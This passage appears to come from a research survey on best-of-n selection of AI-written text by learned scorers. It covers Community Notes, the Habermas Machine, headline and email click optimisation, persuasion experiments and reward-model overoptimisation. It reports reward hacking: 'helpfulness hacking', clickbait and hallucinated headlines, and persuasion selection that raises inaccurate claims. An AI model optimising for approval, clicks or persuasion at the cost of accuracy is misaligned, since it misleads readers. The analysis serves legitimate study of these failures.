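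The Community Notes algorithm, which rewards agreement across viewpoints, gave the Supernotes an average score of 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24 when applied to the participants' ratings. Every Supernote had been predicted to score above 0.4, but choosing the highest of 100 predictions tends to select overestimates. Having only about five ratings per note may also have lowered the scores, because the algorithm pulls notes with few ratings towards zero.

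A second trial better isolated the effect of selection. Twenty people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates for 40 posts, and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time (margin of error 57% to 66%). Under the normal model used earlier for *n* drafts, and assuming that participants' choices contain no noise, this win rate at *n* = 100 implies a within-task correlation of about 0.16, with a range of about 0.10 to 0.23 from the margin of error. De and colleagues do not report this correlation themselves.

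Real choices contain noise. If participants agreed 65% of the time, as Stiennon and colleagues' researchers did on similar summaries, the scorer's correlation with their shared judgement would be about 0.24. Even so, most of the 100 candidates added little, since 16 candidates would have given a win rate of about 58% with the same scorer.

The filters may explain part of the gain. Broken or invented links disqualified 8% of candidates, but the random candidates don't seem to have been checked for them. If every random candidate with a bad link lost, the Supernotes' win rate against those with working links would be about 58%, rather than 61.5%. The 61.5% win rate also pools left-leaning and right-leaning participants, so it doesn't show whether the simulated jury made the notes more acceptable to both sides or simply better.

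### Statements that a group can share

An earlier project, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), measured agreement within groups directly. It put people in Britain into groups of four or five, and each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements of the group's common position. The scorer then used each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate.

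This scorer uses a paragraph each person wrote, while the Supernotes network uses two numbers from each person's rating history. The paragraph suits groups whose members have no rating history, but each person's paragraph has to express their views clearly.

Bakker and colleagues tried combining the predictions by averaging them, by taking the lowest in the group, and by multiplying them together. Of the garden notices, the one allowing dogs at any time has the highest average. The compromise scores higher under the other two rules, by 4 to 1 on the lowest prediction and by 100 to 49 on the product.

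With real groups, the choice of rule made no reliable difference except in one comparison, where choosing by the average prediction left the least satisfied member happier than choosing by the lowest prediction did. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with a high average already tended to suit dissenters. Prediction errors may also have contributed, because the lowest prediction depends on the scorer's estimate for one person, while averaging cancels out some of the errors.

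Bakker and colleagues also compared selected statements with single, unselected statements from the same generator. Groups agreed more with the selected ones. They describe the effect as similar in size to the larger model's 59.4% win rate over a smaller version, which suggests a within-task correlation between 0.1 and 0.2, much like that of Supernotes. The lowest rating in each group also tended to be higher for the selected statements, which is the most direct evidence that selection can help with disagreement.

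### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) develops this design into a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Its scorer, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each member of a group would rank 16 candidate statements. The system then holds a simulated election using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one by a majority wins. If none does, the rule compares chains of victories, such as A beating B and B beating C, based on the size of the majorities.

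The Schulze method suits best-of-n because many drafts are nearly identical. If people voted only for their favourite, three similar compromises could split their supporters' votes and lose to a less popular statement. Under the Schulze method, near-copies don't hurt one another's chances. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, adds that rankings give people less to gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

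But rankings also ignore real differences in how strongly people feel. Two of the three residents prefer the notice that welcomes dogs at any time, so it wins the election no matter how frightened the third resident is.

Participants, not the scorer, make the final choice. They rank several statements that won simulated elections, then write criticisms of their top-ranked one. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and participants vote again.

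Tessler and colleagues compared the system with people by forming 75 groups in which one participant acted as mediator and wrote a statement for the others. Group members preferred the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had instructions and the promise of a bonus, but were not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

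The 56% comes from a comparison with human writing, so it doesn't measure the effect of selection. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed most to the high approval of the system's statements, based on tests that removed parts of the system.

Participants' opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. But statements by human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when the group preferred them, so convergence may come from a good shared statement, whoever writes or selects it.

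The round of criticism seems to have helped more than selection did. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. A separate experiment checked whether they simply favoured the later statement. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the system used them for only some of the new statements, and participants ranked the statements that used them higher. Criticisms give the generator information that no earlier draft contained, including objections that a scorer could only predict.

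The small scorer also predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the researchers prompted without further training. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the trained scorer in every version of the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and a current model might do better.

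### AI notes on the live platform

Li and Bakker ran the first published trial of an AI note writer on X itself, from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast, a model from xAI, searched for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and wrote one draft. ClaimOpinion, a learned scorer from X, checked the draft's quality before submission. The system did not use best-of-n, since the scorer never chose among several drafts.

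The system published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from ordinary Community Notes raters. The table gives the average share of ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

A modern generator can therefore write notes that both sides rate above typical human notes without any selection among drafts. This makes it more likely that much of the Supernotes' 75.2% win rate came from the generator. In the researchers' statistical model, though, the advantage over human notes was about 10 percentage points for raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 and about 1 point for those at +0.5.

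X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing probably explains most of this gap. AI writers can respond only after enough users have flagged a post, and the typical AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.

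*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system on X that does select among drafts. The Community Notes team built this system, called the Community Writer. Two Grok models each write up to three notes for a post, and ClaimOpinion chooses the best note from each model. Other models then reject weak notes before publication, and another deletes published notes that get poor early ratings. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that X displayed.

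That success is weak evidence for the value of choosing among drafts. If ClaimOpinion's within-task correlation were 0.16, the highest-scoring of three notes would beat a random one only about 54% of the time. Choosing suitable posts and removing weak notes probably contribute more to the success. ClaimOpinion also gives each note a single score rather than simulating a jury of individual raters. Its training data include which notes passed Community Notes' test of agreement, but real raters still decide whether a new note passes.

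### Whose agreement counts?

Supernotes draws its jurors at random from the volunteers in its Community Notes data, who may differ from the people who will read the note. The score also captures only one kind of disagreement. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters like a note about a medicine but doctors of both parties think it misleading, the viewpoint number will not show the problem. De and colleagues suggest that a more politically divided jury might suit especially sensitive posts, which would make choosing the jury an editorial decision.

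The Habermas Machine gives everyone in the group one vote, but the scorer predicts what that vote would be. If a prediction is wrong, that person's vote may go to a statement they dislike. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* argues that fairness requires the scorer to be equally accurate for everyone, and warns that it may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English.

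Selection doesn't take into account the opinions of people outside the group. Bakker and colleagues tested the effect of leaving people out by secretly excluding some members' opinions from the process. Those members agreed less with the resulting statements than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, though they rated the writing about equally good. A building manager who drafts a garden rule from questionnaire replies can expect more objections from residents who didn't reply.

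Relying on one scorer also gives that scorer a lot of influence. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. According to Miller and colleagues, X uses ClaimOpinion to decide which new AI writers may publish, so ClaimOpinion's mistakes could affect many writers. Real raters can reject bad notes that it approves, but they never see good notes that it keeps out.

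### Is agreed text accurate?

Agreement is close to the goal itself when the text states a group's position. Tessler and colleagues' system doesn't check facts, and they acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. A fact-checking note, however, also has to be true, so agreement is only indirect evidence of its quality.

That evidence can be strong when the raters are real people. If people who usually disagree both follow a link and find that it supports the note, they have checked it starting from different views. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. But the study covered only one subject, where good sources are easy to find.

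A simulated jury provides much weaker evidence because none of its members reads the source. The network receives only numerical summaries of the post and the note, so a note that misrepresents its source can still get a high score. Banning new links prevents GPT-4o-mini from inventing sources, but not from misreading them or repeating a volunteer's mistake. In the medical debt example, the Supernote repeated the volunteer's argument that a ruling on student loans showed what a president could do about medical debt. No step in the system tests that inference. De and colleagues propose, as a future improvement, checking whether linked pages support a note's claims.

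Li, De and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which models learn to write notes that raters find helpful but that are not accurate. They also expect the text to become blander. In the garden example, if a third notice said "The garden is for everyone to enjoy" and all three residents rated it 6, it would beat both other notices on the average, the lowest prediction, the product and the height of the line in the middle. Only the simulated election would reject it, because both dog owners prefer the notice that welcomes dogs at any time. The manager would still have no rule about dogs, so drafts should have to answer the question before the scorer compares them.

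Selecting for agreement can also exclude accurate notes. If one side dislikes a correct note, the factorisation assigns it a strong slant and a lower score, and a milder or vaguer candidate may replace it. X accepts this drawback because it wants people with different politics to trust the notes it displays. A newspaper's corrections editor would probably want to identify the accurate drafts first and use predicted agreement only to choose among them.

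## What happens when the score predicts clicks or persuasion?

A scorer can learn from what people do after reading a text instead of how they rate it. Companies have trained scorers on clicks and replies, and researchers have trained one on changes in political opinion. Selecting with these scorers usually has the intended effect. Field trials on email subject lines and headlines report gains of 1% to 3%, and a chatbot company reports conversations up to 70% longer. In the persuasion study, selection made open models about a third more persuasive but also less accurate.

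### Nextdoor's email subject lines

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails users individual posts by their neighbours. It used to take the subject line from the first few words of the post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to write better subject lines with ChatGPT.

At first, ChatGPT's lines got fewer clicks than the originals. One post began "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get…". ChatGPT's line, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", was more informative, but its click rate was 56% of the original's. Zeng and colleagues thought it looked like marketing. They then told ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post without editing it, which left less room for invented details and promotional language.

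The scorer's training data came from earlier tests in which Nextdoor had sent the two kinds of line for the same post to different groups of users. A line won if its click rate was more than about 10% higher than the other's. The researchers dropped closer pairs and posts with fewer than 300 emails. This left about 50,000 examples, and the original opening won in 60% of them. They trained the smallest version of GPT-3 to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a line was engaging, and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

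The scorer picked the winning line 66.85% of the time, compared with 42.5% for an untrained GPT-3.5 judge. But if the original opening also won 60% of the test pairs, always choosing it would have been right 60% of the time.

Some of the labels were probably wrong too. If 300 people receive each line and 5% click, each line gets about 15 clicks, and chance alone will usually produce a gap of more than 10% between two equally good lines. One pair differed only by three dots after "Mike's Carwash scratched my car". The version with the dots was labeled the winner, and the scorer chose the other. Zeng and colleagues kept such pairs because readers may respond to small details, but this win could easily be due to chance.

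The live tests compared three systems with the original openings:

| Subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, written from scratch | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT, extracted from the post | −2.8% |
| Extracted line or original opening, chosen by the scorer | +1% |

The system with the scorer also raised the number of weekly users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

The scorer mainly chose between one ChatGPT line and the original opening, rather than among many drafts. Its reported error rates imply that it chose ChatGPT's line for only about 22% of the test posts, so much of its value came from keeping the original when that was better. Choosing between the two at random would have reduced sessions by about 1.4%, halfway between the results for each kind of line. The scorer did about 2.4 percentage points better than that.

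The best of five ChatGPT lines had an average score 1.42 times that of a single line, but a live test with three and five lines showed no clear improvement in engagement over the simpler system. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a technical difference in this test added noise. Another possible reason is that the scorer was trained only to compare ChatGPT's lines with original openings, not with one another.

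Selection took little compute per recipient because the system generated and scored the lines only once per post, and Nextdoor sends each post to about 600 people on average. The company also compared the scorer's predictions with new clicks every day and retrained it if accuracy fell by more than 10%.

### Newer trials on headlines and advertising

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial by the Chinese technology company Baidu, on a content feed with about 100 million daily users. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote several headlines for each item in a single reply. The researchers then tried two ways of choosing among them.

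The first was a bandit, an algorithm that shows different headlines to real users and gradually favors the headlines that get more clicks. It doesn't need to predict anything from the text. The second was a learned click predictor, which took over once the bandit had collected enough data. It used each user's interests, age, education and other details to choose that person's headline.

| Generator | Selection | Change in click rate |
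|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on popular headlines | None | −1.50% |
| Fine-tuned on popular headlines | Bandit | +1.37% |
| Also trained for variety and predicted clicks | Bandit | +2.28% |
| Also trained for variety and predicted clicks | Learned predictor | +2.57% |

The first two rows use the same generator, so selection added about 2.9 percentage points. As at Nextdoor, the candidates included the original headline, and part of the gain probably came from keeping it when the alternatives were worse. The learned predictor added only 0.29 points to the bandit's result, and Chen and colleagues give no margin of error for that difference. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for testing headlines on real readers than for predicting their clicks.

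Predicting clicks from text alone is difficult. *LOLA* (2024) used 17,618 headline tests from the website Upworthy, with an average of 4.4 headlines each. Its best fine-tuned model picked the winner 46.86% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. *LOLA* therefore uses the predictions only as starting estimates for a live test, which needs fewer readers if the estimates are good.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for advertisements, marketing emails and phone notifications. A predictor trained on past campaigns helps shape and shortlist the candidates, and a live test determines the final choice.

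Live testing needs many readers and some time. A building manager can't test drafts of a water notice on 40 residents and then send the best one to the same 40 people. A learned scorer is most useful for texts like this, which have a small audience or go out only once. But these texts also produce too few clicks to train a scorer, so the manager would have to use one trained on other readers' clicks.

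### Longer conversations

The largest gain from selecting for engagement comes from an early chatbot trial, reported in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used an app by Chai Research where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained scorers on signs of interest, such as whether the user replied, asked for a different response or gave a high star rating.

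The chatbot then wrote four replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. With a scorer trained on 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer than with the same chatbot without a scorer. The best version made them 70% longer and increased the share of new users who kept returning by more than 30%. Because both groups used the same generator, the comparison isolates the effect of selection.

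The effect is so large partly because the gains accumulate over a conversation. If a user has a 10% chance of leaving after each reply, the average conversation lasts 10 replies. Reducing that chance to 5.9% extends it to 17. The generator, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 called GPT-J, also probably wrote many dull replies that the scorer could filter out. A current model would leave less room for improvement.

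Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer when they find a chatbot captivating. That is often true, but people may also keep talking because they are lonely or because the chatbot hasn't answered their question. The scorer can't distinguish these cases because they all produce the same label.

### Selecting persuasive replies

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested selection for persuasion as part of three large experiments. Adults in the UK discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to move them towards a particular position. The participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group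 that had no persuasive conversation.

The scorer was a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the generator wrote 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw the one with the highest score.

For the open models, selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned these models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and combining fine-tuning with selection did no better than selection alone.

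For the commercial models, selection added an average of 0.63 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 9.8 points. The table gives the effect for each model.

| Model | Candidates | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
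| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The commercial models gained an average of 0.80 points with 20 candidates and nothing with 12. The number of candidates probably doesn't explain the difference, because under the normal model used earlier, going from 12 to 20 increases the gain by only about 15%. The experiment with 12 candidates had far fewer participants per commercial model, and its margin of error includes a gain of 0.80.

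Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped commercial models less because their developers' extensive training makes their replies more consistent, leaving the scorer less to choose from. This fits the evidence that post-training makes drafts more alike. The main alternatives are less convincing. Unfamiliarity with the commercial models' text can't easily explain the result, because the scorer had learned from conversations with GPT-4o and still did little for GPT-4o. If the commercial models were already near the limit of how much people can be persuaded, the most persuasive ones should have gained least, but in the third experiment they gained most.

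With selection, the small Llama model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o from August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, the scorer was itself built from GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with recruited participants, and used to read 12 candidates at every turn. The result would be much harder to repeat without access to such a scorer.

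Prompting produced a similar gain with less computation. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The scorer only chose among replies to the same prompt, so it couldn't switch to a better strategy during a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think that selection across several prompts could achieve more. Giving the scorer personal details about the participant added less than one point.

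### The cost in accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to find the factual claims in each conversation, then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers.

Selection led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation and lowered the share of claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Both changes increase the number of inaccurate claims. If a conversation without selection contained five claims, 25% of them inaccurate, selection would raise the number of inaccurate claims from 1.25 to about 1.67, an increase of about a third. It would also raise the number of accurate claims from 3.75 to about 4.5.

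In the commercial models, selection caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. It also changed their persuasiveness much less, so this result doesn't show that a stronger scorer would be harmless. Prompting reduced accuracy far more than selection did. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

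It would be easy to conclude that selection worked by finding persuasive falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two ways, and both results suggest that the inaccuracy was a by-product:

- They told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but its persuasiveness fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance.
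- They compared all the experimental conditions while accounting for the total number of claims. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, and in some of the data they were less so.

The first test is fairly weak because the instruction to fabricate barely changed how much the model fabricated. The second is only a correlation across conditions that differed in other ways. But the fine-tuning result points in the same direction. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points without making the models less persuasive, so these models didn't need their false claims to persuade people.

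More likely, people find specific, relevant information persuasive whether or not it is true. Models that supply more of it also make more mistakes. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, though, the 1.15 extra claims would account for only 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added. The rest may have come from choosing claims that answered the participant's own objections.

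### From surveys to ordinary use

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people may behave differently outside a survey. Their participants were paid crowd-workers, who talked for an average of seven turns and nine minutes even though they needed only two turns to earn the fee. It is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, demanding political discussion with a chatbot in ordinary life, where the conditions that make these systems most persuasive may be the hardest to create.

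The researchers are less worried that their sample didn't represent the UK population. When they weighted the data by age, sex and education, the results on model size barely changed. They also cite earlier work in which messages' effects on crowd-workers closely tracked those on representative samples. They expect comparisons between methods to carry over better than exact effect sizes.

A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained, but that experiment didn't use selection. The researchers didn't test selection on finished texts such as leaflets or letters. Without selection, GPT-4o's 200-word messages moved opinion by 6.1 points, and its conversations were 41% more persuasive than the messages. The scorer would also choose only once for a leaflet, rather than at every turn as in a conversation.

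### What the target leaves out

The persuasion scorer was trained to find replies that would change people's opinions, and opinions changed more when it chose the replies. But accuracy was not part of the training target. Even a perfect predictor of opinion change would not favour a true claim over an equally persuasive false one, so this problem is different from over-optimisation, which depends on errors in the score.

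Clicks are a similarly incomplete measure of usefulness. Suppose the building manager emails the water notice and selects the subject line by predicted clicks. "Important news about your water" would probably beat "Water off Tuesday, 9 am to noon", because residents would have to open the email to find out what it meant. The second line is more useful because residents would know when to fill a jug without opening the email, but the click data would count each unopened email as a failure.

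Chen and colleagues trained a headline generator using predicted clicks combined with a penalty for headlines that misrepresented the article. Without the penalty, the predicted click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, but a measure of how well the articles supported their headlines fell from 80.17 to 47.32. They describe the resulting headlines as clickbait or hallucinations. This happened in training, but a selector using the same click score would also favour such headlines whenever the generator wrote them.

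The paper argues that its full system avoided clickbait because reading time rose as well as clicks. The evidence is mixed, since clicks rose by 2.57% and reading time by only 0.87%. If the reading time figure is the total per user, readers spent slightly less time on each article they opened.

Some developers choose targets that reflect users' behaviour over a longer period. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a scorer to predict "Love" reactions to a chatbot's replies, partly because these had the strongest link with whether users were still active after 14 days. Others add a second score. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) steers a model with one scorer that rewards engagement and another that penalises clickbait. The paper's introduction links clickbait to frustrated readers and a gradual loss of trust in news outlets.

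Choosing accurate text that people want to read can still neglect someone's interests. One Nextdoor post began "Good morning neighbors," but the scorer chose ChatGPT's extract, "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car…", as the email subject line, and users clicked on it more. The extract used the post author's own words, so it would have passed an accuracy check. But neither the clicks nor such a check could show whether the author wanted that sentence as the subject line of an email to hundreds of neighbours.

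## Why can the highest-scoring draft be worse as n grows?

Choosing the highest-scoring draft favours drafts the scorer overrates as well as good ones, and both effects get stronger as n grows. Whether the chosen text gets better or worse depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed among the highest-scoring drafts.

The table shows the expected results for three invented scorers, explained below. Zero is an average draft, and one unit is the standard deviation of the drafts' quality, except in the last column, where it is the standard deviation of their clarity.

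| Drafts | Winning score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Quality, rare huge errors | Quality, padding rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose each score is the draft's quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.55. Quality and error each contribute half of that on average, so the quality of the highest-scoring draft is only about 1.77 above the mean.

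The score therefore overstates the winner's quality, by 0.73 with 4 drafts and 1.77 with 100. But the winner's true quality also rises with every extra draft.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors:

expected quality = average quality + share × (score − average score)

The share is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variance of quality and the variance of error. It is one half in the example. A noisier scorer has a smaller share, which makes the gain smaller but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

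### A few huge errors

Now suppose that one draft in 100 contains something, such as an odd symbol, that wrongly raises its score by a random amount of up to several thousand. The other scores are as before. The chance that the pool contains at least one draft with an inflated score is 4% with 4 drafts, 15% with 16 and 63% with 100. If it contains any, the one with the largest error wins, almost regardless of quality. The expected quality of the winner peaks at about 24 drafts and then falls back to that of a random draft, while the winner's score rises into the thousands.

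A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when someone keeps only texts that score above a threshold, assuming that the scorer's error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality much less so, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the remaining texts back to the average for all texts, because an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error alone than from exceptional quality. If large errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead keeps rising with the threshold.

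*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves similar results for best-of-n itself when text quality has an upper limit. If the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, the selected draft's quality approaches that limit as n grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, where large values are somewhat more common, quality levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

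A scorer whose scores correlate better with quality only delays the fall in quality, though the delay can be long enough that the problem doesn't matter. In simulations with up to 512 drafts, the most heavy-tailed scoring errors caused a fall at every correlation the researchers tried. A mildly heavy-tailed error distribution caused no fall in that range, because the fall would start at a much larger *n*.

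Actual scorers may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a scorer with 7 billion parameters, to rate 16,000 short texts from a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for strings of tokens that Starling would overrate, and found only modestly high scores. These results suggest, but don't prove, that Starling's errors aren't heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also point out that real errors probably depend on quality, whereas their theorems about thresholds assume they don't.

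### Errors that reward a fault

Suppose the water notices vary independently in clarity and in courteous padding, and the scorer adds the two. Residents value clarity, but they dislike notices with much more or much less padding than usual. A difference from the usual amount lowers a notice's value to them by 0.3 times the square of that difference, so half a unit of extra padding lowers it by 0.075 and two units lower it by 1.2.

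The highest-scoring of four drafts is clearer than average and only slightly more padded, so residents prefer it. The highest-scoring of 1,000 exceeds the average by about 2.3 units in both clarity and padding, and by then further padding hurts quality more than further clarity helps. Quality peaks between 60 and 100 drafts. With about a million, the highest-scoring draft would be no better than a random one.

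The selected draft's quality rises and then falls with *n* only if the harm from padding grows faster than the amount of padding. If each unit of padding did the same harm, selection would either help at every *n* or hurt at every *n*. The faults to worry about are therefore those that do little damage in small amounts, such as courtesy, detail or sentiment.

Quality can also fall because the scorer is more erratic about bad drafts than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The highest of *n* normal scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n), so the best wrong answer eventually catches up with the best right one. This happens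 at about:

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose the scores of right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The highest-scoring wrong answer is then estimated to overtake the highest-scoring right one at about 23 drafts. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.3 instead, this happens at about 260. The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores how many answers of each kind there are. A writing scorer could have the same weakness if it was trained on thousands of ordinary notices and very few strange ones. Its scores for strange notices would be little better than guesses, and with enough drafts one of them would get the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that errors like these can make best-of-n worse than choosing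 at random, even when the errors are normally distributed.

A scorer's pairwise accuracy is only a limited guide to whether quality will fall as *n* grows. With 64 drafts, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores, but drafts that score this high appear in few of the pairs used to measure accuracy. In one of Gui, Shao and colleagues' simulations, quality fell at large *n* even though the scorer ranked up to 82.8% of pairs correctly. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until *n* approaches 1,000.

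### The founding experiment

Measuring such curves with people would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large scorer in place of human judges. This "gold" scorer, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions. The researchers trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and used them to select responses. They then used the gold scorer to check whether the selected responses were better.

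The gold score first rose and then fell as *n* increased. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence between selected and ordinary responses, the results fitted a simple formula:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. The gain peaks at d = *a* / (2*b*), where *a* and *b* depend on the scorer.

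For example, if *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, the peak would be at *d* = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 148 drafts.

| Drafts | KL divergence | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat around its peak because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Sixteen drafts give 90% of the largest possible gain, and 1,000 drafts, though past the peak, still give 95%. In a case like this, generating too many drafts wastes computing but lowers quality only slightly.

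The formula also fits the invented examples. For large *n*, the expected maximum of *n* normal draws is roughly 1.4 times *d*, so with independent normal errors the gain would grow linearly with *d* and never peak. The scorer that rewards padding gives a gain of approximately *d* × (1 − 0.3*d*), which peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the fall mainly to selected texts becoming unlike those the scorer learned from, so that its rules of thumb no longer hold.

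Larger scorers and more training data raised the gold score and reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its responses were already better before selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A better generator may therefore not remove the need to limit *n*, though the experiments covered only two generator sizes.

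*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with newer models. The gold scorer had 70 billion parameters, the trained scorers had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and *n* went up to 8,192. The largest gain from selection grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. In the paper's theory, extra drafts stop being useful once the KL divergence passes roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

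Only about 6% of their test prompts asked for creative writing. For one of these, a request for motivational story topics, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad drafts than of good ones. If that is common in writing, outstanding drafts are rarer than the normal distribution implies, and a large *n* is less likely to produce one.

### Tests with human judges

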